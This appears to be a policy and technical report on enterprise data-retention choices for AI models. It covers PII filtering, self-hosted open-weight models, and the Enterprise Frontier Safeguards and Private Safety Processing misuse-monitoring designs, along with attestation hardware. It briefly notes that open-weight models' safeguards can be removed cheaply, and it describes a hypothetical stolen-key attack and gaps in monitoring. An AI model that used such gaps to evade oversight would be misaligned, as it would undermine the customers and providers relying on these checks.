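An organisation that can't accept a model's retention terms can use another commercial model under zero data retention (ZDR), send only low-risk work to the model it wanted, remove confidential details before sending anything, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Switching to another commercial model takes the least effort and is probably the most common choice. Running an open-weight model gives the organisation the most control, but no provider monitors its use for misuse.

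### Another model or another workspace

A bank that refuses Fable can keep its analysts on Claude Opus under its existing ZDR agreement. Opus is somewhat less capable, though an analyst summarising a loan file may hardly notice. A programmer who leaves an agent working overnight on a large program is more likely to notice the difference.

A rival such as OpenAI may offer its strongest model with ZDR, but the bank would need a new contract and another legal review, and would have to retest every application it had built around Claude. Estimates of how long such a change takes are rare. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it expected to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could leave most of its other models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese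 AI* (2026).

If only some of the bank's work is confidential, it can confine Fable to a separate workspace for the rest. The workspace is easy to set up, but it is hard to keep confidential material out of it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code follows the retention setting of the workspace it runs in. A programmer who opened a confidential project in the Fable workspace would therefore send the code to the 30-day log, and nothing would block the request. An agent with access to the bank's shared drives could do the same without being asked. The bank therefore has to restrict which files people and agents can open from that workspace. A law firm would gain little from this arrangement, because almost everything it handles belongs to a client.

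### Removing details before sending

Software can replace names, account numbers and passwords with placeholders before a prompt leaves the organisation. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that does this (OpenAI, 2026). It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the unmasked text can stay on the organisation's own machine.

The filter reads up to 128,000 tokens in one pass and scores each token against 33 labels. One label means "not private", and the other 32 cover eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a private detail, continues it, ends it or forms the whole of it. A search method called the Viterbi algorithm then picks the best-scoring consistent sequence of labels, so a phone number can't end before it begins. The bank's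 software replaces each marked stretch with a placeholder. If it numbers the placeholders and keeps a list of what each one replaced, it can put the original details back into the model's answer.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. OpenAI published its own tests, and two outside studies followed. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 benchmarks, and Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026), in *ASIRF*, compared it with their own system. In the table, recall is the share of private details that the filter found, and precision is the share of masked text that was private.

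| Text | Recall | Precision | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text in six languages | 98.0% | 94.0% | OpenAI |
| Passwords and keys in source code | 96.5% | 74.7% | OpenAI |
| Medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% | OpenAI |
| The same, after extra training on similar text | 96.0% | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| Medical questions | 81.8% | 32.4% | Uppala |
| Financial documents in English | 49.0% | 63.8% | Uppala |
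| Finance | 27.0% | 67.6% | Priyadarshini and Ghanem |
| Healthcare | 20.6% | 73.0% | Priyadarshini and Ghanem |

The testers scored partial matches differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Large differences partly reflect disagreement about what counts as private. Uppala found that the filter caught account numbers in standard formats in the financial documents but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits. Priyadarshini and Ghanem argue that sensitivity depends on the field. Their lowest figures probably reflect details that a hospital would want to hide but that fit none of the filter's eight categories.

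A detector's score can depend heavily on how personal data is defined. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports that a newer detector found 95 per cent of the driving licence numbers in one dataset when scored against the study's own labels, but 60 per cent against the dataset's original labels.

The filter also relies on nearby text. In OpenAI's tests it found 71 per cent of passwords and keys when a phrase just before them identified what they were, and 36 per cent when they appeared alone. It found even fewer when the explanation came much earlier in the text, which is a problem for contracts that define a term on page 2 and give the details in a schedule at the end.

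Even 98 per cent recall leaves gaps in a long document. If the filter catches each detail with probability r, independently of the others, then

chance of catching all n details = rⁿ

A filter that catches 98 per cent of private details has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of catching all 50 in a loan file. At Uppala's 82 per cent for medical text, it would miss nine of the 50 on average.

It is also uncertain how well the filter works in languages other than English. Uppala measured scores close to zero for names in Persian and Ukrainian, while OpenAI reported good results for Arabic and Russian. Both results could be right, because Uppala used encyclopaedia-style sentences, on which the filter did poorly even in English. A bank with customers in Kyiv would have to run its own test.

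An organisation can improve the results with some work. OpenAI's extra training used a tenth of the available examples, but somebody has to label such examples by hand. Priyadarshini and Ghanem instead gave small open-weight language models a few dozen written definitions for each field. The best model found 80 per cent of the sensitive details in finance and 76 per cent in healthcare. But about half of what it flagged in finance was not sensitive, and masking that much harmless text could remove information the main model needs to answer the question.

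None of this protects confidential business content. OpenAI's announcement includes a sample email about a product launch. The filter masks both people, the phone number, the project file number and the launch date, but a reader still learns that the company plans a rollout in the second quarter. The eight categories do not include company names or share prices, so an email about a merger would keep the target's name and the price per share. The filter can remove a password from source code, but the valuable part is usually the method, which the model has to see to improve it. OpenAI made much the same point about users' chats in the New York Times case.

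Masking therefore suits a hospital better than a chip designer. Under HIPAA, a hospital can treat a record as de-identified if it removes 18 listed types of identifier and doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. The filter can help remove identifiers, but OpenAI warns that it is neither an anonymisation tool nor a compliance certification, and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial work.

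### Running an open-weight model

An organisation can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The prompts then never reach a model provider, so there are no retention terms to accept. The organisation can also keep using the model if the developer later changes its terms for newer versions.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's gap as the time since a public commercial model first scored as high on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

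By this measure, Ergo matches Claude Fable 5 and Kimi matches Fable 5.1. So a bank that refused Fable 5 in June could have run a model of similar measured ability on its own machines by December, though Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by then.

Other estimates of the gap are mostly longer than Kimi's. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A bank's loan files are more like a private benchmark, so the bank should probably expect the longer gap. The gap matters less for short jobs, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that both open and closed models can handle tasks of less than eight hours.

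American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on these models, based on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, but this became public only when an outside developer identified the underlying model.

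The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees, attributes this adoption to low cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best commercial models. It doesn't list data retention among the main reasons. Three companies are a small sample, and the chairs were investigating dependence on China, so they may not have asked much about other suppliers' data terms.

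### What control costs

Large models need expensive hardware. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes eight of them just to hold the model.

Suppose a bank can rent a server with eight such chips for an illustrative $25 an hour, or $219,000 a year. At Fable's base price, a request with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs 15 cents. The server costs less than Fable only if the bank sends more than about 4,000 such requests a day, even before paying for staff or a backup server. A large bank could easily reach that volume, but a small clinic could not and would have to use a much smaller model.

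An organisation can avoid running its own hardware by renting an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. Mozilla's September figures include an open-weight model that scored two points below Fable 5 at 30 per cent of the price. But the host receives the prompts, so the organisation has to check the host's retention terms just as it would Anthropic's.

Rob Gregory of Optiv told Forlini that companies that bring AI in-house are "trading control for responsibility". The organisation has to install security updates, control access and decide what to keep in its logs. It must also judge whether the model is trustworthy. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The House committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.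 Running one in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China but doesn't address that concern.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. This is only a recommendation, but a power company that adopted Kimi to avoid Anthropic's log could have to replace Kimi too. Choosing Ergo would avoid that risk but leave the company about three months further behind.

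### Does a strict rule move use out of sight?

When a bank replaces Fable with Opus under ZDR, Anthropic still checks each request, but if the bank runs Kimi itself, no provider does. An intruder on the bank's server could use the model to attack someone else, and only the bank could notice. The bank can run its own classifiers and store its own logs, and it knows its staff better than a provider does. But it can't compare its traffic with other customers' traffic, and it may not have anyone assigned to monitor for misuse.

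A retention rule can therefore reduce detection overall if it drives enough customers away. Suppose 100 customers would all use Fable under ZDR if they could, and that per-request checks would catch a share p of misuse. With a retention rule, 25 accept the log, which catches a further share c of misuse among them. Another 70 use other commercial models under ZDR, and 5 run their own models without any monitoring. If misuse is equally common in each group, the rule improves detection only if

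25c > 5p, or c > p/5

If per-request checks catch half of all misuse, reviewing the log has to catch at least another 10 percentage points to make up for the five customers who left. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few customers moving to unmonitored models can cancel much of the benefit of logging those who stay.

Unmonitored models can already do harm. The House committee reports that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that a Zhipu model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. In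 South Korea, an attacker who broke into several large banks that autumn reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These cases don't show displacement, because attackers have good reason to avoid a monitored service whatever terms it offers to banks.

There is little evidence that Anthropic's rule pushed legitimate businesses to open-weight models. Forlini reports, from interviews and without figures, that companies are looking at open models and "sovereign AI", meaning control over their own chips, cloud systems and models. Nvidia's reported preference for its own Nemotron models is the closest to a documented case, but Nvidia would have reason to use them anyway.

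The timing also suggests that the rule was not the main cause of open-weight adoption. The House committees opened their inquiry in April 2026, two months before the rule took effect, so American companies were already using Chinese models widely enough to worry the committees. Some companies may have moved more work to open-weight models after June, but spending data would hardly show it, because companies can use these models without paying the developers. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

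Anthropic has since let eligible customers store the text themselves, so an organisation that objected only to the provider holding a copy has less reason to leave and run its own model.

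## How can misuse be detected when the provider holds no data?

Detecting misuse requires someone to store prompts and responses for a while, but this can be the customer instead of the provider. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer can keep the text in its own cloud account, where software searches it for signs of misuse and alerts the customer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) can work the same way, though it also has a version in which OpenAI stores the text in encrypted form. Both companies promise that their staff can't read the text, with some exceptions.

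Neither design avoids storage altogether. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research explains in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He considers the approach entirely feasible because security teams have worked from indirect indicators for a generation.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

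Suppose the bank from the earlier examples wants its analysts to use Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic accepts it for EFS.

The bank first sets up storage in its own cloud account, currently Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. It writes an access policy that lets the monitoring software read the files, decides which employees may open them, and turns on audit logging. It can also encrypt the files with its own key. Anthropic refers to workspaces "on" EFS, which suggests the bank could use EFS for Fable alone and keep its older arrangement, now called Legacy ZDR, for teams that use Opus.

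When an analyst asks Fable about a loan file, the per-request check still examines the prompt and response. The system then sends both to the bank's storage, as part of what Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. This suggests that one of them holds the text briefly beforehand. The bank should therefore ask what happens if its storage is unavailable, for instance because an administrator deleted a permission by mistake.

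Automated systems analyse a rolling window of the bank's most recent traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a password or key. Anthropic didn't give the length of the window when it announced EFS. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, but a bank that deleted everything after an hour would leave the software nothing to compare. So there is presumably a minimum retention period, and 30 days is the obvious guess.

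If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank's security team can collect the case from the bank's storage or through an API and feed it into a SIEM, software that gathers security alerts from all of a company's systems. Leaving out the text is useful even inside the bank, because dozens of people may see an alert, including staff at an outside security firm, and most of them should not be reading about, for example, an unannounced merger.

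A cleared employee of the bank then opens the conversations in the bank's own storage and decides whether the alert is right. Regulated customers had asked for this arrangement. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes EFS as helping zero-retention customers spot misuse themselves.

### Who runs the analysis, and what Anthropic learns

Different companies run the software, depending on how the customer buys Claude:

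| Route | Who runs the analysis | In the November 2026 beta? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Yes |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not yet running | No, "coming soon" |

Pogorelec writes that on Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the whole data flow stays inside the cloud company's environment. A bank that chose Bedrock to keep its text away from Anthropic can therefore use EFS and still keep it away. In September, Anthropic also promised support for Claude Enterprise, the chat subscription for office staff, but that product isn't on the beta's list, so EFS may be available in the analyst's software before it is available in the analyst's chat window.

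Anthropic says that flags go "directly to the customer" and that no review by its employees is "required", but it didn't say in the announcement whether its staff can see that a flag exists. On its own platform, Anthropic probably still receives something like the classifier results it keeps under older zero-retention agreements. On Bedrock, it may learn nothing about a flag unless AWS or the customer tells it.

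A bigger uncertainty is whether Anthropic keeps flagged text under EFS. In the documentation that describes EFS, Anthropic applies its two-year limit for flagged sessions "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place". EFS is a zero-retention arrangement, so the clause appears to cover it, but that would contradict the promise that no copy remains after the transfer. Anthropic may have written the clause for Legacy ZDR and not updated it, or it may still keep what the per-request check flags. A security firm, whose ordinary work sets off classifiers, should get the answer written into its contract before relying on EFS.

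### What the customer gives up and pays

Anthropic says that EFS doesn't change how the model behaves, what the API costs or how many requests a customer may send. But customers using EFS can't submit new batches (large queues of requests that Anthropic processes later) or run Managed Agents sessions. If the bank also encrypts the data with its own key, it can't use structured outputs on Fable, the feature that forces an answer into a fixed format. Loan-review software that needs forty named fields would then have to request them in the prompt and check the result itself.

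Features that store data with Anthropic, such as file uploads, fall outside EFS just as they fall outside Legacy ZDR.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS. The customer's cloud provider bills it for storage, for reading and writing files, and for egress, which means moving data out of the cloud. The last item depends on how often the monitoring software reads the same text. Ignoring the small fees for individual reads and writes, a 30-day month costs roughly

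G × W × s + 30 × G × n × e

where G is the number of gigabytes the bank produces each day, W is the number of days it keeps them, s is the monthly price of storing a gigabyte, e is the price of moving one out, and n is how many times the software reads each piece of text.

Suppose the bank runs 5,000 sessions a day of 2 megabytes each, or 10 gigabytes a day, and keeps them for 30 days. At illustrative prices of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage and 9 cents per gigabyte for egress, storage costs $6 a month. Reading each session once adds $27 a month, and rereading the whole 30-day window every day adds $810. Bedrock customers would probably avoid most of the egress charge because the data stays within AWS.

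Staff would cost far more than even the highest of these figures. As Help Net Security points out, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If the software raised one false alarm for every 2,000 sessions, the bank would get two or three a day, or about 900 a year. At 45 minutes each, they would take about 680 hours, or about 40 per cent of one employee's working year. The bank might go years without a real case. A large bank already employs people who investigate alerts about its own staff, but a small clinic would probably have to hire an outside firm and then decide whether that firm may read its patients' records.

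### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system keeps the per-request checks that zero-retention customers already have and adds automated analysis of related interactions.

Under "ZDR with PSP", the bank's text is kept in storage that the bank has to set up and control, as it would for EFS. In the other version, OpenAI stores the text on its own infrastructure. OpenAI said in August that it would encrypt this text with keys the customer controls and that its staff would have no copy of those keys.

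The monitoring software still has to read the text unencrypted, whoever holds the key, so the design depends on giving a program access that the company's employees don't have. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, discusses tools for this such as confidential computing, which shields data in a computer's memory from whoever operates the machine.

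When the software detects possible misuse, it sends OpenAI a safety signal containing only a category and a severity, such as "cyberattack, high". It sends the full alert to the bank, which can investigate using records from its own systems.

OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account, so it may suspend a customer without anyone at OpenAI having read what the customer wrote. The customer can appeal, and can choose to share relevant text to show that the work was legitimate. But if a law firm's suspicious prompts came from a client's fraud case, the firm might need the client's permission before sharing them, and would have to work without the model in the meantime.

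### What OpenAI has launched

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August 2026, while testing it with early customers. It planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By 23 November, OpenAI's API documentation listed both versions of PSP among its data controls and referred customers to the white paper and a setup guide. PSP therefore seems to have moved past the preview, though OpenAI still decides which customers qualify. The documentation still lists ordinary ZDR, so PSP hasn't replaced it. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

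Since August, OpenAI has changed at least its description of the version it hosts, which is now called Private Retention with PSP. In the November terms, OpenAI promises "encrypted" logs without saying who holds the key, and excludes human review "unless required by applicable law". If only the customer had the key, OpenAI couldn't read the logs even under a court order. So either OpenAI now has some way to decrypt them, or the exception means it would ask the customer to cooperate. A customer that agreed to the August description should ask OpenAI which of these is true.

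Private Retention may also limit where a customer's data can be stored. OpenAI offers regional storage in Europe to customers on Private Retention, but for Canada, Australia, Japan and several other regions it lists only ordinary ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring as qualifying. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw those two options from a model, so a Canadian bank moved to Private Retention might also lose its Canadian storage for that model.

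### The designs side by side

| | EFS with customer-held storage | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud account | Customer-controlled storage | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted |
| What the software compares | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions | Related interactions |
| Who runs the software | Anthropic, AWS or Google | OpenAI | OpenAI |
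| Who can read the text | Customer's staff | Customer's staff; OpenAI if the customer shares it | OpenAI, only if the law requires it or the customer shares it |
| Who sees the alert | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Who can suspend access | Customer; presumably also Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer or OpenAI | Customer or OpenAI |
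| Who qualifies | Organisations that Anthropic approves | API customers that OpenAI approves and that set up storage | Customers that OpenAI notifies |
| Status | Public beta since 23 November 2026 | In OpenAI's documentation by 23 November 2026 | In OpenAI's documentation by 23 November 2026 |

OpenAI's exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material applies to both of its versions. When announcing their systems, neither company said how far back its software looks. This omission is significant because both descriptions could fit a window of three days or 30, and only the longer window would catch an attacker who works slowly.

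Customer-held storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options within EFS, and a customer can turn on only those it needs. A bank that chose automated review but not its own storage would have EFS, but Anthropic would still hold its text. Anthropic calls the zero-retention arrangement "EFS ZDR" in its documentation, which is the name a legal team should look for.

The biggest difference between Anthropic and OpenAI used to be who held the evidence. In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case evidence and the vendor to keep the alert. For eligible customers, EFS brought Anthropic's approach most of the way to OpenAI's.

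### Google and Microsoft

Google's arrangement for its restricted Gemini 4 model comes closest to these designs, since Google says the logs are kept in the customer's own environment. But Google doesn't describe anything like a Safety Case that would let the customer investigate.

Microsoft's automated review for the OpenAI models it hosts stores no text. That satisfies customers who want no copy kept anywhere, but it means the review can't compare the text of a request with the text of earlier ones. A Microsoft customer who wants Claude monitored across requests, without the provider holding a log, has to wait until EFS is available on Foundry.

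### A stolen key, from Friday to Sunday

In a hypothetical case, a programmer at the bank accidentally publishes an API key on a public website. The bank's loan software uses the key on weekdays to send thousands of similar requests for summaries. On Friday evening, a thief finds the key and starts using it to prepare an attack on a company that supplies hospitals.

| | What the thief asks for | What the per-request check sees |
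|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | Explanations of how a remote-access product checks passwords | Ordinary technical questions |
| Saturday | A program that tries many passwords, supposedly to test the bank's own systems | A plausible security test |
| Sunday | Help sorting files copied from the supplier | Routine office work |

Under ordinary zero retention, the provider deletes each request after it passes the check. The bank might notice the theft from an unusual bill, but neither it nor the provider could find out what the thief had done. Even if the bank kept its own logs, they wouldn't include the thief's requests, which go straight to the provider.

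With EFS, the text from all three days, including the thief's, goes to the bank's storage. On Saturday the monitoring software can combine several clues: a key normally used to summarise loans is suddenly being used to write programs, at the weekend, and questions about passwords come just before a tool for guessing them. If the software creates a Safety Case at 10 p.m. and the bank has a security team on duty at night, somebody can read the stored conversations, see that no employee wrote them, and cancel the key within an hour. Sunday's requests would then fail. If the team works only office hours, the case waits 35 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, and the thief finishes the job before then.

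ZDR with PSP goes the same way until Saturday night. The bank receives a full alert, but OpenAI also receives its signal and can act on it. If OpenAI suspends access at midnight, the attack stops even though everybody at the bank is asleep. In general,

time until access stops = time to detect + the shorter of the customer's and the provider's response times

EFS gives the same protection only if Anthropic or the cloud company also acts on alerts. Anthropic didn't promise that in its announcement, where it wrote that customers' "people take it from there".

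However, a quick suspension would also stop the loan software, which uses the same key. On a weekday, the bank would have hundreds of unfinished reviews before it understood why. OpenAI can't tell from a category and a severity alone whether the user is a thief or one of the bank's own security testers, who might ask for exactly the same program. The bank can reduce the damage by giving each application its own key.

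Once the key has been disabled, someone should warn the supplier. The bank's staff can find the supplier's name in the stored text. OpenAI's staff can't, because the signal doesn't contain the name, and Anthropic's staff can't read it under EFS. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic notified the affected organisations itself, but here the supplier depends on the bank, which may not want to disclose that it lost a key. Gogia said of OpenAI's design that zero retention moves the forensic burden but doesn't remove it.

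Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the conversations on its own servers. It tells customers to investigate with information from their own systems, but the bank's systems have no record of what the thief typed. Unless OpenAI lets the bank open the encrypted log, the bank would know something serious had happened but have little evidence to investigate. The bank should settle with OpenAI, before any incident, whether it can open the log.

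### Is it still zero retention?

MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, argues that Anthropic has more access to the data than its label implies. It prefers the term "zero data custody", because the customer holds the text while Anthropic keeps "a standing read permission". Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped shape the system, describes it similarly but approves of it: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

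The label is accurate by the usual definition, because zero retention has only ever restricted storage by the provider, not by the customer. Anthropic now says that under EFS "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Software access isn't new either, since the per-request check under ordinary ZDR also reads everything.

EFS adds a lasting copy that the customer must keep and software that can revisit it. Under Legacy ZDR, a customer could arrange for no record to exist anywhere once its analyst had closed the window, but under EFS it can't. Stripe, the payments company, describes the arrangement as "retaining conversation logs", though in its own AWS environment. Calling this zero retention is bound to mislead some people unless the description specifies whose retention is zero.

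Whether the difference matters depends on why the organisation objected to the provider's log in the first place:

| Objection | Ordinary ZDR | Customer-held storage | OpenAI's Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider would hold a copy | Resolved, apart from exceptions | Resolved, apart from exceptions | Not resolved |
| The provider's staff might read it | Resolved, apart from exceptions | Resolved, apart from exceptions | Resolved unless the law requires review |
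| A court could demand it from the provider | Mostly resolved | Mostly resolved | Not resolved |
| A court could demand it from the customer | Resolved if the customer keeps no log | Not resolved | Depends on the customer's access |
| No copy should exist anywhere | Resolved, apart from exceptions | Not resolved | Not resolved |

Customer-held storage addresses the objections companies raised most often in the dispute over Fable. A software company that promised its 400 customers it would add no new holders of their data can keep that promise if its cloud provider is already on the list of holders. A broker-dealer must already archive its business communications, so another store in its own account adds little burden.

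A law firm might see it differently. If it has told a client that it keeps no record of AI-assisted work, it would have to change that promise or not use Fable. It would also be creating documents that the other side could demand in litigation. Privilege would protect many of them, but the firm would have to review them to find out which. For a European company, the text it stores is personal data, so the company has to justify how long it keeps the text and handle erasure requests. Each conversation it deleted early would leave a gap in the record that the monitoring software analyses.

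A plaintiff suing the provider could argue that the standing permission, which lets the provider's software read a customer's storage at any time, gives the provider legal control of the contents and so obliges it to produce them. The provider would have a good answer, because the customer owns the account, holds the key and can withdraw access. But in early December 2026 EFS had been in public beta for less than two weeks, so courts had had no real chance to consider the question.

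OpenAI has named its versions more carefully, using "ZDR" only where the customer controls the storage. It calls the other version Private Retention, so a buyer can tell from the name that OpenAI keeps something. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a provider stores data, for how long, and what it does with it. The answers are more useful than the label for both companies' products.

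The word "customer" also needs care, because the company with the Anthropic contract may not be the one whose data is in the prompts. Anthropic is working to support software vendors that build on Claude, and the vendors quoted in its announcement describe different arrangements. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, says the data stays in its customer's environment under the customer's keys. Cognition, which sells AI programmers, says its customers' data and identities "never leave our side". If the bank used a product like Cognition's, Anthropic might hold nothing, but the vendor could have a rolling record of the bank's work, so the bank would also have to check the vendor's retention terms.

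## Can customers check these promises, and what does monitoring lose?

A bank that keeps its own storage under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) or Private Safety Processing (PSP) can check where its text is and which accounts have opened the files, but it can't see what the provider's software does with the text after reading it. Hardware that can prove which program is running is already on sale, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that proof in its announcement or public terms. Providers also lose some oversight, because a customer that reviews its own alerts can ignore them, hide them or take too long to review them.

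### From a promise to a proof

Five kinds of assurance are common. The table starts with the one that depends most on the provider's honesty.

| Assurance | What the bank gets | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A right to sue or leave if the provider breaks its word | That the bank would ever find out |
| Outside audit | An independent opinion on the controls the auditor tested | Whatever the auditor didn't test, and whatever has changed since |
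| Access log | A record of who opened the text | That the log is complete, and what the reader did next |
| Customer-managed keys | The power to cut off access | What the provider does while the key still works |
| Protected hardware with attestation | Proof of which software handles the text | The chip makers, and the software itself |

A contract is the weakest evidence that a provider keeps its promises, but it covers the most. Only a contract can limit what a provider does with things like billing records, so a bank needs one whatever other evidence it gets. Mortensen (2025) writes in *Introducing OpenPCC* that "contractual promises will be broken", but this is a sales pitch, since Mortensen's company offers a technical alternative. A more common problem is that providers lawfully change the terms.

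For example, Anthropic gives no end date for the temporary zero data retention (ZDR) for Claude Fable, but AWS's documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud ends it on 31 December 2026 for EFS-eligible customers. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic with these models for up to 30 days. The documentation also describes customer-held storage and customer-managed keys as plans, although Bedrock was part of the EFS beta that opened in November. The documentation may be out of date. If it is current, a bank could find in January 2027 that AWS is storing up to 30 days of its prompts.

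Audits vary a lot in value. OpenAI lists a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm tests a company's security controls, and several ISO certificates. It also lists a STAR Level One entry, which is a questionnaire the company fills in about itself. An auditor may check that staff lose their access when they leave without checking what a misuse detector does with a loan file. A narrower audit would be more useful. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models in protected hardware, gives the example of AWS's Nitro servers. AWS designed them so that its own operators can't get into customers' machines. Outsiders would find that hard to verify, so a third party examined it. A group of banks could ask for the same kind of examination of the EFS monitoring software.

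Access logs work best when the provider doesn't write them. Under EFS with customer-held storage, the bank's own cloud account can record each file the monitoring software opens. But the software is supposed to open every file, so an improper read looks much like a proper one. The bank can notice an unusual volume of reads, or reads at an unusual hour, but it can't tell from the log whether the software deleted the text afterwards.

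A bank that suspects something can use its key to shut the provider out, but it loses its own access too. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, which covers customer-managed keys for its workspaces, warns that data is permanently inaccessible without the key and that there is "no backout plan". A customer that wants to stop using its own keys has to create a new workspace and leave the old data behind. Rotating the key doesn't lock anyone out of old data, because the earlier text stays readable. A key that lets the misuse detector read the data also lets any other program the provider runs on that data read it.

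### How hardware can prove what is running

Encryption alone can't solve this, because a model has to read the text. Researchers have built systems that compute on encrypted text, but they are very slow. *OpenPcc*, a June 2026 paper on private model serving, cites one that produces about 0.2 tokens a second. At that speed, a 200-word answer would take more than 20 minutes.

The text must be readable somewhere, and confidential computing makes that place as small as possible. This place, called a trusted execution environment, can be a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory can't read it. The hardware also turns off debugging tools that could reveal what the program is doing. Models run mostly on graphics chips, so those need the same protection. Nvidia's H100 has it, and also encrypts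 the data that passes between the graphics chip and the processor.

Isolation on its own would only hide the provider's program from view. The bank also needs to know which program it is, and remote attestation tells it. In *OpenPcc* (2026) the process runs like this:

1. When the server starts, the protected machine creates a pair of encryption keys. The private one never leaves the machine.
2. The processor and the graphics chip each measure what they are running. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chips sign these measurements.
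3. An outside verifier checks both sets of evidence and signs a token that covers them. The prototype uses a service run by Intel, and the token lasts five minutes.
4. The bank's software checks the token before it sends anything. It confirms the verifier's signature, compares the measurements with published values, and makes sure that the public key it received belongs to the machine described in the token.
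5. The bank encrypts the prompt so that only that machine can read it. The gateway in between passes on text it can't decrypt.
6. The machine answers, encrypts the response, and wipes the prompt and the intermediate numbers before the response leaves.

The key check in step 4 is easy to overlook. The bank's software joins a random number from the verifier to the machine's public key and calculates

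SHA-512(random number, public key)

which has to equal a value inside the signed token. Without this check, an attacker in the middle could forward a genuine token together with the attacker's own key. The bank would then see perfect evidence about an honest server and encrypt the loan file for someone else.

### What the bank still has to trust

The first weakness is that anyone who got hold of the chip makers' signing keys could forge the evidence. It therefore helps if the chip maker and the provider are different companies, and *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's and Google's private AI clouds because in each case the same company runs the service and vouches for the hardware. Another weakness is side channels, which sometimes let an attacker infer secrets from timing or from patterns in encrypted memory. *OpenPcc* leaves these attacks out of scope and relies on the chip makers to fix them.

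A software fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one party controls the build, the others can't rule out that it added something. They prefer a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same code and get identical results. Few banks would do these checks themselves, so in practice they would trust whoever did.

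A buyer should also ask where the encryption ends. If the provider decrypts a prompt before forwarding it to protected hardware, the provider can read it. Cloudflare's servers remove the ordinary layer of encryption from requests sent to OpenAI's American and European API addresses. For attested processing, the bank's software would have to add a second layer inside that one.

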